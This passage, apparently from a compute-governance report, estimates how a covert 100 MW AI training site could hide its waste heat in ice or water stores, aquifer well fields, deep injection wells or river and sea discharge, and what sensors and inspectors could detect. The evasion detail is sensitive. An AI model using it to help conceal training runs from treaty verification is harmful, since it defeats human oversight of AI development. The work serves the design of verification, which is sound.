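| Cheyenne Mountain at full cooling capacity (calculated) | 7.9 MW | 3 days | 2.1 TJ |
| Reference case | 100 MW | 100 days | 864 TJ |

The reference case produces about 400 times as much heat as Cheyenne Mountain's reservoir could absorb. But a run at the treaty draft's strict limit of 10^24 operations produces only 0.3 MW, which the same reservoir could absorb for more than 80 days. A run of 10^25 operations, at 3 MW, would need about 210,000 cubic metres of water or 85,000 cubic metres of melting ice. Storing either would take a large cavern, but not an unreasonably large one.

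Military planners considered larger loads on paper. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Utilization of Nuclear Power Plants in Underground Installations* (1963) covers missile sites and command centers, with plans for isolation lasting "days or weeks". One of its charts compares how much ice or water different kinds of 100 MW power plant would need to absorb nearly all their waste heat for 30 days. A 100 MW nuclear plant of that era would reject more than 200 MW of heat, so by the arithmetic above it would need 4 to 5 million cubic metres of water for the 30 days. The underground plants that designers had sketched were much smaller. The one for NORAD, the air-defense command that later moved into Cheyenne Mountain, was 6 MW, and the others that can be identified as conceptual designs were 10 MW at most.

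The manual mentions a much longer period in a study for an underground command center near Fort Ritchie, Maryland, which concluded that nuclear plants there could run in isolation for at least a year. But the site was short of water, and the study recommended a design that would still use 150 gallons a minute. The design would not condense the steam from its turbines, so the steam presumably had to leave the site. The study is therefore not evidence that a closed store could absorb the reactor's heat for a year, even though the reactor could run that long without fuel deliveries or outside air.

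The U.S. Army's 1983 manual also suggests boiling water and venting the steam, which reduces the store needed for that heat by a factor of 10 to 25. But AI chips run too cool to boil water at normal pressure, and a plume of steam would reveal a secret site. The manual, which deals with loads far below 100 MW, warns that without such an outlet the cost of sealed power and cooling systems can "dictate the cost of the entire facility".

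### Where the heat goes before and after

A water store used for a single run does not need recharging. The water can start at the natural temperature of the rock, and after the run the operator can leave it in place while the heat seeps away over several years. A 100 MW run with no heat outlet at any time is therefore physically possible, if someone excavates and fills the 7 million cubic metres.

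Making ice releases as much heat in advance as the ice will later absorb by melting, and the refrigeration machinery adds more. A perfect machine moving heat from 0 °C to surroundings at 30 °C would use 11% as much energy as the heat it moved, and a real one might use about 30%. At 30%, making the ice for the reference case would take 72 gigawatt-hours of electricity and release about 1.1 × 10^15 joules, more than the training run itself. Spread over a year, that is about 36 MW of heat. The operator would be running a large refrigeration plant, with the same kind of outdoor cooling equipment that makes ordinary data centers easy to find.

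Cold weather can provide some of the cooling. Geisler, Urbanski and Witzig (1978), in *Ice Pond Cooling of a Power Plant*, studied a hypothetical northern site where ice made in winter would help cool a 1,000 MW nuclear plant all year, with water as cold as 4.5 °C. In the reference case, the ice would cover a square kilometre to a depth of almost 3 m. Winter air could also re-cool a store of warm water using little more than pumps and fans. Either method saves most of the refrigeration energy, but the stored heat still goes into the air.

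Refrigeration during the run is easier to avoid. The U.S. Army's 1983 manual estimates that chillers between the store and the equipment add about 20% to the heat, and it recommends cooling equipment directly with liquid wherever possible. AI data centers already cool their chips this way, so they are better suited to a closed store than the air-cooled electronics of the Cold War were.

A store of water or ice helps much less if the operator trains one model after another, because once the store is warm, heat has to leave as fast on average as the computers produce it. Using the store for one 100-day run each year would cut the average release to about 27 MW, but only because the computers would be off for the other 265 days.

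### Choosing when to release it

A small store can delay the release of heat by hours, but it can't hold months of it. A 100 MW site that trains continuously and stays sealed for 12 hours a day needs only 34,000 cubic metres of water, twice the volume of Cheyenne Mountain's reservoir, but it has to release 200 MW during the other 12 hours. Staying sealed longer requires more water and a stronger release. For six days out of seven, the site needs about 410,000 cubic metres and an outlet that can release 700 MW on the seventh day.

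Pausing the training during each release makes the burst smaller. If the computers run at power P while the site is sealed, then stop while it releases heat at rate R, the fraction of time they spend training is

R ÷ (R + P)

If the computers produce 100 MW of heat and the outlet removes heat from the store at 100 MW, the computers are idle half the time while the store empties, and a 100-day run takes 200 days. With a 300 MW outlet, the run takes 133 days. To finish in 100 days with half the time idle, the operator would need twice as many chips, which would also fill the store twice as fast.

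Pausing releases does not reduce the total heat. The 200-day schedule still includes 100 days' worth of releases at 100 MW, the same as a site with no store. A sensor that took readings at random times would detect the release just as often on average, though it might take longer to detect the first one. The schedule helps only if the operator can predict when someone will measure, for instance from satellite pass times, and the warmth fades before the next measurement.

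The other choice is to release the heat slowly. With a store that could hold almost all the heat from the run, the operator could train at 100 MW for 100 days while releasing only 10 MW, then keep releasing 10 MW for another 900 days. Koopmanschap and Barten think ordinary data centers start to escape notice at around 10 MW. But a site with a tenth of the chips could do the same training in 1,000 days, releasing the same 10 MW with no store. The store would save the operator about two and a half years, but building it would mean digging out millions of cubic metres of rock. The time saved might still be very valuable, because Epoch AI expects computing per megawatt at Google's Omaha site to rise tenfold in little more than four years.

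## Can groundwater or deep wells carry the heat away?

An aquifer is a layer of sand, gravel or porous rock whose pores are full of water. Unlike an underground reservoir, it needs no digging except for wells. It also takes in heat much faster than solid rock does, because the water carries heat directly to the grains instead of the heat having to spread slowly from a tunnel wall. Winick, Kitz and Adams (2025), in *Reducing Data Center Peak Cooling Demand and Energy Costs*, calculate that warming a cubic metre of water-filled rock with 10% pore space by 1 K takes 2.8 megajoules. Only 15% of that heat goes into the water, and the rest goes into the grains.

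Permeability, a measure of how easily water flows through a rock's pores, varies enormously. *Techno-economic performance of reservoir thermal energy storage for data center cooling system* (Oh et al., 2025) models an aquifer near Golden, Colorado, that is about 650,000 times as permeable as the shale above and below it. Wells can move water through the aquifer, and the shale keeps the water from leaking out.

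The usual arrangement is a pair of wells called a doublet. One well extracts cool groundwater, which picks up the data center's heat in a heat exchanger, and the other injects the warmed water back into the same aquifer some distance away. No water evaporates or reaches a river, so only the underground temperature changes.

### Wells for 100 MW

If the groundwater warms by 10 K, the reference case needs 2.4 cubic metres per second, or about 20 million cubic metres over 100 days. At 50 litres per second per well, that flow takes 48 extraction wells and 48 injection wells.

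A well that delivers 50 litres per second is good but not exceptional. The University of Cambridge's *System Performance* gives a range of 1 to 100 kilograms per second for injection into a single well, and the University of Groningen has eight wells that each move 69 litres per second. But if each well delivered 5 litres per second, the reference case would need almost 1,000 wells.

The number of wells needed for a 100 MW data center differs about threefold between two designs. Oh and colleagues use two doublets (four wells) for a 5 MW data center, which scales to 80 wells for 100 MW. *Aquifer thermal energy storage following up on the TU Delft geothermal well*, a feasibility study for the Delft University of Technology, describes a system with 46 wells for 19 MW, which scales to about 240. The Delft system is mainly for heating buildings, so it presumably works with a smaller temperature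 change or less flow per well.

A larger temperature rise reduces the number of wells needed. With a rise of 25 K, from 15 to 40 °C, about 20 doublets would be enough. Most countries limit the temperature of injected water to between 15 and 25 °C, which would constrain a licensed operator more than a secret one. AI chips can use fairly warm cooling water. *Grid Impact of Reservoir Thermal Energy Storage for Data Center Cooling* (Halloran, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assumes a cold well at 30 °C and a hot well at 40 °C.

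Permeability also determines how far the water level falls around each extraction well and rises around each injection well. At 50 litres per second in 50 m of clean sand, the level at the well changes by only 3 or 4 m. In the Colorado aquifer, which is twice as thick but much less permeable, it would change by very roughly 90 m. Halloran and colleagues allow for a total pressure drop of 10 bar, at which the pumps for the reference case would draw about 3 MW.

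### When the warm water comes back

A doublet stops cooling properly when the injected warm water reaches the extraction well. This is called thermal breakthrough, which *A Novel Coupled bES-FEM Formulation with SUPG stabilization for Thermo-Hydro-Mechanical Analysis* (2024) defines as a rise of 0.1 °C at the extraction well.

The warmth travels more slowly than the water, because the water keeps losing heat to cooler grains as it advances. In an aquifer 50 m thick with 20% pore space, the water injected by one of the 48 wells would spread about 117 m in 100 days, but the warmth would spread only about 60 m. The total volume of aquifer that warms by 10 K is

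8.64 × 10^14 J ÷ (2.8 × 10^6 J/m³·K × 10 K) ≈ 31 million m³

which covers about 0.6 square kilometres at a thickness of 50 m.

For a single doublet in still groundwater, the time until breakthrough is

t = (π/3) × (c_aquifer/c_water) × D × L² ÷ Q

where the c's are heat capacities per cubic metre, D is the thickness of the aquifer, L is the distance between the wells and Q is the flow. Delaying breakthrough for 100 days takes a distance of about 110 m, or 210 m for a year and 670 m for ten years. If the operator arranged all 96 wells like the squares of a chessboard, alternating extraction and injection every 100 m, they would cover about one square kilometre and breakthrough would come after about 110 days. Even then the cooling would fail only gradually, because part of the water reaching each extraction well would still be cold.

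In real aquifers, coarse layers let some of the warm water through early, and natural groundwater flow pushes the heat to one side. At a Swedish installation, *ATES system monitoring project, first measurement and performance evaluation* found traces of warm water reaching the cold side, and the system recovered only 33% of its stored heat in the first year. That is a poor result for winter heating, but it would matter little to an operator who only wants to get rid of the heat.

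### What people have built

Aquifer thermal energy storage, a mature technology for heating and cooling buildings, stores summer heat around one set of wells and winter cold around another. *Global application, performance and risk analysis of Aquifer Thermal Energy Storage (ATES)* (Fleuchaus, 2020) counted more than 2,800 systems, 85% of them in the Netherlands. TNO's *Smarter storage* (2025) lists data centers among the Dutch users. Together, the 2,800 systems supply about 2.5 terawatt-hours of heating and cooling a year. The reference case would put a tenth as much energy into one aquifer in 100 days.

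The largest system in Fleuchaus's list serves Eindhoven University of Technology. Fleuchaus gives its capacity as 20 MW in one place and 30 MW in another. At Stockholm's Arlanda airport, an aquifer has provided cooling in summer and heating in winter since 2009. The airport's operator, Swedavia, calls it the world's largest of its kind, although Eindhoven's system has more wells and four times the flow.

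| | Capacity | Wells | Maximum flow | Temperature change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eindhoven | 20–30 MW | 36 | 830 L/s | 6–9 K (calculated) |
| Arlanda | 8–10 MW | 11 | 200 L/s | 10–12 K (calculated) |
| Colorado data center (model) | 5 MW | 4 | 92 L/s | 13 K |
| Reference case | 100 MW | 96 | 2,400 L/s | 10 K |

The reference case therefore needs about three times Eindhoven's flow, which is a large increase but not an absurd one. It would also be affordable, since Eindhoven's system cost €14.7 million and even five of them would cost very little compared with 100,000 AI chips. At the efficiency projected for Google's fifth Omaha building, the load would be only 20 MW, which Eindhoven's existing system could handle.

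These are maximum capacities, though, and both systems also take heat out of the ground. Shanghai provides better evidence about the total amount of heat. Its textile factories began injecting cold water in winter and pumping it up for cooling in summer, and by 1984 the city had more than 400 wells that stored 1,100 terajoules of cold a year, according to Fleuchaus. That exceeds the reference case's 864 terajoules, but it was spread over a whole city and a longer period. Many of China's early systems later shut down because their wells or heat exchangers clogged.

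Groundwater cools at least one supercomputer without any seasonal reversal. The Pawsey Supercomputing Centre's *Groundwater cooling system* describes how the center, in Perth, Western Australia, pumps water at about 21 °C from the Mullaloo aquifer through a heat exchanger and injects it back 8 or 9 K warmer. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, estimated that the system would save 14.5 million litres of cooling-tower water in its first two years. Evaporating that much water over two years would remove an average of about 0.56 MW, so the heat load was probably near half a megawatt, or 1/200 of the reference case.

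In simulations of a 2.5 MW version at the Perth site, thermal breakthrough occurred after 2.7 to 4.3 years. Injecting some cool groundwater between the warm and cold wells made breakthrough happen sooner but slowed the warming afterwards, with a net benefit after about five years. Up to ten existing wells in the area warmed by at least 0.1 °C, and one by 6 °C.

American laboratories have since studied much larger loads, but only on paper. The main aim of this work is to save electricity on hot afternoons. *NLR Analysis Identifies Reservoir Thermal Energy Storage as a Solution* (Halusker, 2025) describes studies by the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) and its partners of data centers of 5, 30 and 70 MW in Colorado, Texas and Virginia. The joint report, *Data Centers and Subsurface Thermal Energy Storage*, concluded that all the systems could work for at least 20 years. It stressed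 that the economics depend on a shallow, thick and highly permeable formation.

Winick and colleagues consider a hypothetical 100 MW data center in Texas that sends all of its heat underground at the summer peak, with its chiller and outdoor coolers switched off. During those hours, it would operate as a hidden site would have to. NLR's *Project Phase 1 Report* (2026) considers a thermal load of 1,000 MW and stores from 4 to more than 1,000 gigawatt-hours. The reference case, at 240 gigawatt-hours, is well within that range. But Halloran and colleagues, who modelled a load of the same size, represented the aquifer as a simple tank that costs nothing, so their results are evidence about the electricity grid, not about wells. In August 2026, commercial-scale demonstration sites were still only a goal, according to Bersine's *Computing Facilities Can Save Big and Keep Cool by Looking Underground*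 (2026).

The obstacles may be smaller for a government than for a company. *New research points to groundwater as tool for cooling data centers* (2026), from the US groundwater industry association NGWA, summarizes a University of Illinois paper that describes the main barriers as economic and institutional, not technical. According to the paper, salty aquifers, contaminated groundwater and flooded mines would all be suitable for cooling.

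### Injecting water deep underground

Water from a deep well is too warm for cooling. Groundwater typically reaches 30 °C at a depth of about 700 m. The geothermal doublet at Delft pumps 350 cubic metres of water an hour from 2 km down at 75 to 80 °C, according to Delta, TU Delft's news site.

An operator could still inject warm water into deep rock, which would work very well as far as heat alone is concerned. Water at 40 °C would be cooler than the rock it entered, so no extra heat would ever rise from the rock to the surface.

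The difficulty is supplying the water, which has to come from a river, the sea or a shallow aquifer and doesn't go back. Even if the water warms by 30 K, the reference case would use 0.8 cubic metres per second, roughly the water supply of a city of 350,000 people. That adds up to 7 million cubic metres over 100 days. Taking that much from a shallow sand aquifer would lower the water table by the equivalent of about a third of a metre over 100 square kilometres.

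Delft injects 97 litres per second into one well, but it extracts the same amount from the same layer, which keeps the average pressure steady. A waste-disposal well has no extraction well to relieve the pressure. Large oilfield disposal wells take perhaps 10 to 40 litres per second, so the site would need 20 to 80 of them. Some formations accept water under its own weight, while others need tens of bars at the wellhead. Regulators usually cap the injection pressure below the level that would fracture the rock. At 100 bar, the site's pumps would draw about 10 MW.

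Wells also clog more with water from elsewhere. River water carries silt and bacteria, its oxygen turns dissolved iron into rust, and minerals can precipitate when it mixes with deep brine. All of this material narrows the pores around the well, so maintaining the flow takes more pressure. A shallow doublet can avoid much of this by keeping its groundwater sealed from the air, and a 100-day run allows less time for deposits to build up.

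Injection can also cause earthquakes, because higher water pressure in a fault reduces the force that clamps its two sides together. Between 1962 and 1966, the US Army injected about 600,000 cubic metres of chemical waste 3.7 km below the Rocky Mountain Arsenal, near Denver. Earthquakes began within weeks, and the largest, of about magnitude 5, came the year after injection stopped. In Oklahoma, oilfield disposal helped raise the number of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more from about two a year before 2009 to roughly 900 in 2015. Most disposal wells cause no earthquakes that anyone feels. But the reference case would inject more than ten times the Denver volume in 100 days, and an operator could not rule out in advance that a nearby fault was close to slipping.

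### What would show, and when

An aquifer system is most visible during construction. Drilling 96 wells would take several rigs many months, and carrying the full flow would require trenches for a main pipe about 1.2 m across. Satellites could easily see this work, although it would look much like a waterworks or an irrigation scheme.

Finished wells are easy to miss. Germany's parliament building, the Reichstag, gets some of its heating and cooling from 12 wells, and Fleuchaus suspects that few of its more than three million yearly visitors realize how the building stays warm. The wells may also be far from the computers. At Arlanda airport, the aquifer is a couple of kilometres from the terminals, according to Power Technology. Deep wells can slant, so the wellhead doesn't show where the water goes. *A Geothermal Well Doublet for Research and Heat Supply* (2020) describes a design for Delft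 in which each well reaches about 1,400 m sideways.

Once the pumps start, pressure changes spread much faster than heat, within hours or days in an aquifer sealed by clay or shale. How much a neighbour could detect from a well depends on the layout. If extraction and injection wells alternate, their effects on pressure largely cancel beyond a few hundred metres. If all the extraction wells were in one block and all the injection wells in another 1.5 km away, warm water would take much longer to reach the extraction wells. But with that layout, water levels 5 km away could change by several metres in a sealed layer of clean sand 50 m thick.

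Satellites might also detect changes in groundwater temperature and level, because both can move the ground. By comparing radar images taken at different times, analysts can measure rises and falls of a few millimetres to a centimetre, most reliably over buildings and bare rock and least over crops and forest. With the expansion coefficient that Oh and colleagues use, warming a 50 m aquifer by 10 K would lift the ground by 5 to 8 mm. In firm sand, changing the water level by a few metres would move the ground only a millimetre or two, but changing it by tens of metres could move the ground a centimetre or more. Soft clay moves further. Shanghai began injecting water in the 1960s because too much pumping had made the city sink.

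An area of sinking ground beside an area of rising ground would be good evidence that water is moving between two groups of wells, but it would not show why, since geothermal plants and water suppliers also move water. Microseismicity, the tiny earthquakes that sensitive instruments record when fluid pressure shifts rock, can likewise indicate moving fluid without showing its purpose. A balanced doublet in soft sand might cause no earthquakes that a distant network could detect, but deep one-way injection is much more likely to cause detectable ones.

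The heat takes far longer to appear. If the top of the aquifer is 30 m down, heat conducted upward would peak at the surface about 16 years after the run, at around 0.4 watts per square metre, and would warm the surface by less than a tenth of a kelvin. Moving groundwater can carry the heat to a river or spring instead. Where 10 cm of water a day passes through the aquifer, the heat travels about 55 m a year, so it would take almost 20 years to reach a river 1 km away. A spring might flow faster within days because of the extra pressure, but its water would still be at its usual temperature.

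In fractured lava and limestone with caves, however, water can run through open channels and come out warm within days or weeks. A shallow gravel aquifer beside a river could also leak warm water during the run. The thermal signature would then closely resemble that of a discharge into open water.

The heat would be much easier for an inspector to detect if drilling were allowed. The warmed part of a 50 m aquifer would stay measurably warm for decades, and an inspector could map it by lowering a thermometer into a few wells. Existing wells might be enough, as the simulated warming around Pawsey suggests. Like warm tunnel walls, the map would indicate how much heat had gone in but not its source.

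### Where an aquifer would not work

An aquifer could hide 100 MW of heat for a single 100-day run if the geology is suitable and the operator can drill enough wells. Suitable geology is common. Fleuchaus cites estimates that usable aquifers lie under about 60% of US land and that 65% of the world's people live where conditions are at least moderately suitable.

Plentiful groundwater is less common where people build deep bunkers. Solid granite is good for tunnelling because little water flows through it, but that also means a well there may yield almost nothing. Loose, water-filled sand is good for wells, but tunnels dug in it flood. A site inside a mountain would probably have to pipe its water to sediments in a nearby valley, which adds a pipeline and a second location where someone could look for signs of the site.

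Heat buildup over time also limits how long a site can run. Running at 100 MW for a year would warm more than 2 square kilometres of a 50 m thick aquifer by 10 K, and ten years would warm more than 20. A permanent site would need either a very large well field or some way to cool the aquifer again. The design by Oh and colleagues cools it with dry coolers, which are banks of fans that blow winter air over pipes of warm water. The coolers have to remove the heat stored in summer as well as the heat the computers are still producing, so a 100 MW site of this design would release well over 100 MW into the air in cold weather.

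## What happens when the heat goes into a river, lake or sea?

A once-through cooling system can put the full 100 MW into open water immediately, without excavation or a field of wells. If the water warms by 10 K, the system needs a flow of 2.4 cubic metres per second, roughly the sewage flow of a city of a million people. But the warm water comes out where a boat or a satellite can measure it, so an operator who wants to avoid notice depends on dilution.

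### Dividing the heat by the flow

If the discharge mixes evenly with a river, the river warms by

ΔT = P ÷ (ρcQ)

where P is the thermal load, ρc is the heat capacity of a cubic metre of water (4.18 megajoules per kelvin) and Q is the river's flow. For 100 MW:

| River flow | Roughly | Temperature rise when fully mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m³/s | A large stream | 24 K |
| 10 m³/s | A small river | 2.4 K |
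| 100 m³/s | Somewhat more than the Thames at London | 0.24 K |
| 1,000 m³/s | Half the Rhine where it enters the Netherlands | 0.024 K |

The season can matter as much as the choice of river. A river that carries 400 cubic metres per second in March may carry only 70 in August, so the same heat would warm it by 0.34 K instead of 0.06 K. An operator running for 100 days may not be able to avoid the low-flow months.

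River temperatures change by several kelvin with the weather, so nobody would notice a 0.24 K rise at a single point. Good thermometers, accurate to about 0.01 K, could measure it if placed upstream and downstream of the site, but sunshine or tributaries between them could also cause a difference that small.

### The plume before it mixes

The fully mixed figure applies only far downstream. Closer to the outlet, the heat stays in a narrower, warmer plume. Lau (1971), in *Temperature Distribution Due to the Release of Heated Effluents into Channel Flow*, worked through an example of a typical river 91 m wide, 4.6 m deep and flowing at 0.3 metres per second, or about 127 cubic metres per second. An outlet on one bank releases water 11 K warmer than the river, carrying about 400 MW of heat. The jet pulls in cold water so fast that 78 m downstream it is only 4 K warmer than the river, in a strip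 about 18 m wide.

This is near-field mixing, which depends on the speed, buoyancy and shape of the discharge. After the jet has slowed down, far-field mixing takes over, and it depends on the currents and turbulence already in the water. Jirka (1992), in *Technical Guidance Manual for Performing Wasteload Allocations*, a manual for the US Environmental Protection Agency, notes that an outlet's designer can usually influence the near field, where mixing takes minutes to tens of minutes. The far field is much slower. In a river, the plume's width grows only with the square root of the distance, so its temperature falls at the same rate. For a small outlet on one bank, Lau's solution simplifies to

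ΔT = P ÷ (ρc × d × √(πDUx))

where ΔT is now the rise along the near bank, d is the river's depth, U is its speed, x is the distance downstream and D measures how fast turbulence spreads heat sideways. With 100 MW in Lau's river, the results are:

| Distance downstream | Rise along the near bank |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 1.6 K |
| 500 m | 0.7 K |
| 1.5 km | 0.4 K |
| About 9 km (fully mixed) | 0.19 K |

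A winding river mixes faster, perhaps within 3 or 4 km. Lau points out that in a wide river, the extra warmth is often insignificant before it reaches the far side.

The formula also implies that the length of bank warmed by more than a given amount grows with the square of the thermal load. A 100 MW load would warm about 270 m of bank by more than 1 K. The same computing may soon need only 20 MW, and the stretch warmed by that much would then be little longer than the jet itself.

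Whether the plume floats makes a big difference to what a satellite could see. Water at 25 °C is about 0.2% lighter than water at 15 °C, which is enough to keep a slow-moving plume on top. Engineers predict this with the densimetric Froude number,

F = u ÷ √(g × (Δρ/ρ) × h)

where u is the plume's speed relative to the water below, g is the acceleration of gravity, Δρ/ρ is the fractional difference in density and h is the plume's thickness. Below about 2, the plume stays on top as a thin layer. Above that, it mixes downward. Lau gives 5 or 6 as typical for an outlet in a river, so a river plume usually reaches the bottom and then hugs the bank. *Model for Shore-Attached Thermal Plumes in Rivers* (1978) likewise describes plumes in turbulent rivers that are warmest along the near shore.

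Lakes and seas have weaker currents than rivers, so warm water more often floats in a layer on top. *Can resistant coral-Symbiodinium associations enable coral communities to survive climate change?* found that the warm water at a nuclear plant's outlet in southern Taiwan stayed in the top 3 m and had no effect below 7 m. Such a plume keeps nearly all its heat near the surface, where an infrared camera can detect it.

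### Outlets below the surface

A submerged outlet gives the warm water time to mix as it rises. Many power stations use a diffuser, a long pipe with a row of small openings, because many small jets pull in cold water faster than one large jet. A diffuser across the whole of Lau's river could bring the temperature rise close to 0.19 K within a few hundred metres instead of several kilometres. It could not lower the temperature rise below that, because the same heat would still enter the same flow.

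Deep water dilutes the heat better than shallow water. Jirka explains that jets in shallow water can fill the whole depth and draw in water they have already warmed, which weakens the dilution. In deep water, the plume normally rises, spreads out at the surface and forms a stable warm layer.

The plume may not reach the surface if the water is stratified, with lighter water on top of denser water. As the plume rises, it mixes with cold, deep water and becomes denser, until it is as dense as the water around it. It then spreads sideways at that level, often as a thin but very wide layer. Jirka calls this trapping.

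In a lake, trapping happens mostly in summer. Suppose the surface is at 22 °C and the deep water is at 8 °C. If an operator takes in deep water and warms it by 10 K, the discharge is at 18 °C, still cooler than the surface. It would stay below the warm layer if released at depth, or make a cool patch if released at the surface. Conditions are similar at the lake-cooled data center in Hunan province. In an estuary, fresh river water often lies over salt water, and about 3 extra grams of salt per kilogram cancel the buoyancy from 10 K of warming.

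The heat from a trapped plume remains in the lake, however. The reference case would warm 0.2 cubic kilometres of water by 1 K. That is the volume of a lake with an area of 10 square kilometres and an average depth of 20 m. When the surface cools in autumn, the layers mix and bring the stored heat up. A thermometer on a cable could detect it earlier.

### How the heat leaves the water

Eventually the heat passes from the water to the air. As a USGS (US Geological Survey) study of lakes from the 1950s explains, adding heat to a lake doesn't change the sunlight or the infrared radiation it receives from the sky. The surface therefore has to warm up until it loses the extra heat through evaporation, contact with the air and its own infrared radiation. For modest temperature rises, the loss is

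P = K × A × ΔT

where A is the surface area and K is the surface exchange coefficient, which combines all three kinds of loss. Lau's representative value is equivalent to about 35 watts per square metre per kelvin. For a closed lake, which has no significant outflow, that gives

A × ΔT = 10^8 W ÷ 35 W/m²·K ≈ 2.9 km²·K

To lose an extra 100 MW, a lake has to be 1 K warmer than normal over 2.9 square kilometres, or 10 K warmer over 0.29 square kilometres. A 1 square kilometre lake would warm by about 3 K. Depth affects only how long the warming takes. A lake mixed to a depth of 10 m reaches about two thirds of its final temperature rise in two weeks, so a 100-day run would produce nearly the full rise.

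The coefficient depends mostly on the wind and the water temperature. For *Observation and Assessment of Heat Transfer Coefficient of Thermal Discharge*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) spent three days in July measuring conditions from boats near a nuclear plant on the South China Sea. Three methods gave coefficients between 48.5 and 50.4, and evaporation accounted for 73% of the extra heat loss. A fourth method, from a Chinese engineering standard, gave 176. They traced this to a mistake in converting units. Anyone who used the higher figure to check a suspected lake would expect less than a third of the real temperature rise.

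Cold, still conditions have the opposite effect. In *Characterising industrial thermal plumes in coastal regions using 3-D numerical simulations*, Faulkner, Bulgin and Merchant (2021) calculated the extra heat loss from the plume at Heysham, on England's west coast, on two days. It was 70 watts per square metre in a wind of 1 metre per second and 258 in a wind of 8.5. Dividing by the plume's average excess temperature gives coefficients of about 14 and 47 watts per square metre per kelvin. On a calm day, the 100 MW would need an excess of 1 K over about 7 square kilometres rather than 2.9.

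Cooling ponds provide a rough check. According to the European Nuclear Society's glossary, a power plant with 1,300 MW of electrical output needs about 10 square kilometres of pond to keep its cooling water at 21 °C in cool weather. A nuclear plant of that size rejects about 2,600 MW of heat, or 260 watts per square metre of pond. At 35 watts per square metre per kelvin, the pond would be 7 or 8 K warmer than normal, which is believable for water at 21 °C when the air is at 12 °C.

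This limit makes a small lake a poor place to hide the heat. Unlike the calm-water estimate by Teague and colleagues, it doesn't depend on depth or current, so it applies to any closed lake, including any near the military complex outside Beijing. The main way around it is to use a large lake. If the heat spread over 30 square kilometres, the average temperature rise would be only 0.1 K.

A river or open sea avoids the limit by carrying the warm water away before it loses much heat. In Lau's typical river, only about 2% of the heat enters the air in the first 3 miles (5 km), and at that rate the water would travel roughly 270 km before losing two thirds of it. The heat leaves over such a large surface that the water can be only very slightly warmer than normal. In a lake where a plume 1.5 m deep drifts at 3 cm per second, about 40% of the heat would leave in the first 3 miles.

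Even a modest sea current can keep the temperature rise within the range of natural variation. Teague and colleagues calculate that if 200 MW enters a body of water 100 m wide and 10 m deep, a current of 0.17 metres per second limits the rise to 0.3 °C. For 100 MW, half that speed would be enough. They compare this rise with natural variations of 0.3 to 0.5 °C in the steadier ocean basins. The comparison is reasonable for a single thermal image, but averaging many images could reveal a smaller rise, because the discharge stays in one place while natural variations move around.

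Water also loses the extra heat quickly once the computers stop. A lake mixed to a depth of 10 m loses about 95% of it in six weeks, and a river carries it away in days. Rock or an aquifer would still be measurably warmer years later.

### Plumes from power stations

No published study has measured the plume from a 100 MW data center, but there is plenty of evidence from coastal power stations, which release more heat. These stations normally return water about 10 °C warmer than they took it in, according to *Response of growth and development of the Pacific oyster*. Few plume studies give the amount of waste heat, so the figures below are estimates based on each station's size and assume that every unit was running.

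| Power station | Waste heat | Measured warming | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heysham, England | 3,700 MW | Up to 4.7 and 7.4 K on two days | About 2 km long, 0.6–0.9 km wide |
| Angra, Brazil | 3,700 MW | 5 K near the outlet | About 2 m deep |
| Southern Taiwan | 3,700 MW | 2–3 K at the outlet site | Top 3 m |
| Wushashan, China | 3,000 MW | More than 2 K close to the outlet | Up to 31 km² more than 1 K warmer (yearly average) |

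For the Heysham results, Faulkner and colleagues compared images from the Landsat 8 satellite with a computer model. They counted water as part of the plume if it was at least 1.5 K warmer than its surroundings. The plume ran southwest as the tide went out and northeast along the coast as the tide came in. The model predicted these directions correctly but made the plume too narrow, and it missed about half the area the satellite showed. Calculations for a site that nobody has measured could easily be wrong by as much.

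Multiplying the area of the Heysham plume by the heat loss per square metre gives only 140 to 310 MW, or 4 to 8% of the station's waste heat. The tide must have carried almost all the rest beyond the visible plume. After many tides, that heat forms what *Remote sensing of power station thermal discharges* calls a well-mixed background field. This field holds most of the heat but is much harder than the floating plume to distinguish from natural warmth.

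Of the four, only Angra's flow is available. The station takes in 120 cubic metres of seawater per second, according to *How Much Is Too Little to Detect Impacts?*, and the water near the outlet averages 32 °C, compared with 27 °C in most of the bay. At full power, the reactors should warm that flow by 7 or 8 K. The measured difference is only 5 K, which suggests that the discharge had already mixed with bay water, or that the reactors were not always at full power.

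An enclosed bay holds heat longer. *Temporal and Spatial Characteristics of Thermal Discharge of Xiangshan Harbor* (2025) used 80 Landsat images, most of them from 2008 to 2023, to study Wushashan and a second coal plant, Guohua, in a narrow bay south of Shanghai. Only about half a square kilometre near the outlets was more than 2 °C warmer than normal. The area more than 1 °C warmer was far larger and changed with the tide. At Guohua it ranged from 0.5 square kilometres on a strong incoming tide to 35 on a weak outgoing one.

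The plume area of 120 square kilometres given for the weak outgoing tide at Wushashan is probably too high. At 35 watts per square metre per kelvin, an area that size would lose at least 4,200 MW, more than the plant's entire waste heat. The figure may include natural temperature differences between shallow and deep parts of the bay.

The largest plume in these sources came from the Younggwang nuclear plant in South Korea. Teague and colleagues cite a study that used satellite images to trace the plant's warm water up to 100 km from the outlet. The plant generates about 5,900 MW of electricity, so it releases about 11,000 MW of waste heat, or 110 times as much as the reference case. It also discharges the water at the surface from a single point.

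If the warmed area were proportional to the heat discharged, 100 MW at Heysham would produce a plume of 3 to 5 hectares, and 100 MW at Wushashan would warm about 1 square kilometre by more than 1 °C. The Heysham figure is probably too high, because strong currents dilute a small discharge proportionately more than a large one. The Wushashan figure is more plausible, since it is of the same order as the limit for a closed lake. The choice of water therefore matters more than any other factor, and a sheltered bay would have perhaps 20 times as much warm surface as a strongly tidal coast.

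### Open water in winter

Melted ice can reveal a very small temperature rise in an ordinary photograph. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) lists melted ice downstream of a cooling outlet among the possible signs of an undeclared reactor, but warns that an operator may be able to mask or disperse a heat signature. Melted ice would also be a possible sign of a data center.

If all the heat from a 100 MW site went into melting ice, it would melt about 28,000 cubic metres a day, or 9 hectares of ice 30 cm thick. In steady cold, the area of open water stops growing when it loses heat as fast as the site supplies it. With the air at -10 °C, open water loses very roughly 200 to 350 watts per square metre, so 100 MW could keep at most 0.3 to 0.5 square kilometres free of ice.

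Farther downstream, some of the heat would thin the ice rather than keep the water open. A standard engineering formula for heat transfer from flowing water to ice suggests that the water in Lau's river has to be about 0.4 to 0.8 K above freezing to keep the surface clear at -10 °C. The 100 MW plume stays that warm for about 0.5 to 1.4 km along the near bank. Once the plume has fully mixed, the river would be 0.19 K above freezing. It would freeze over, but the ice would stop growing at about 25 cm thick. The thinner ice would be hard to see from above, but someone could find it by drilling holes.

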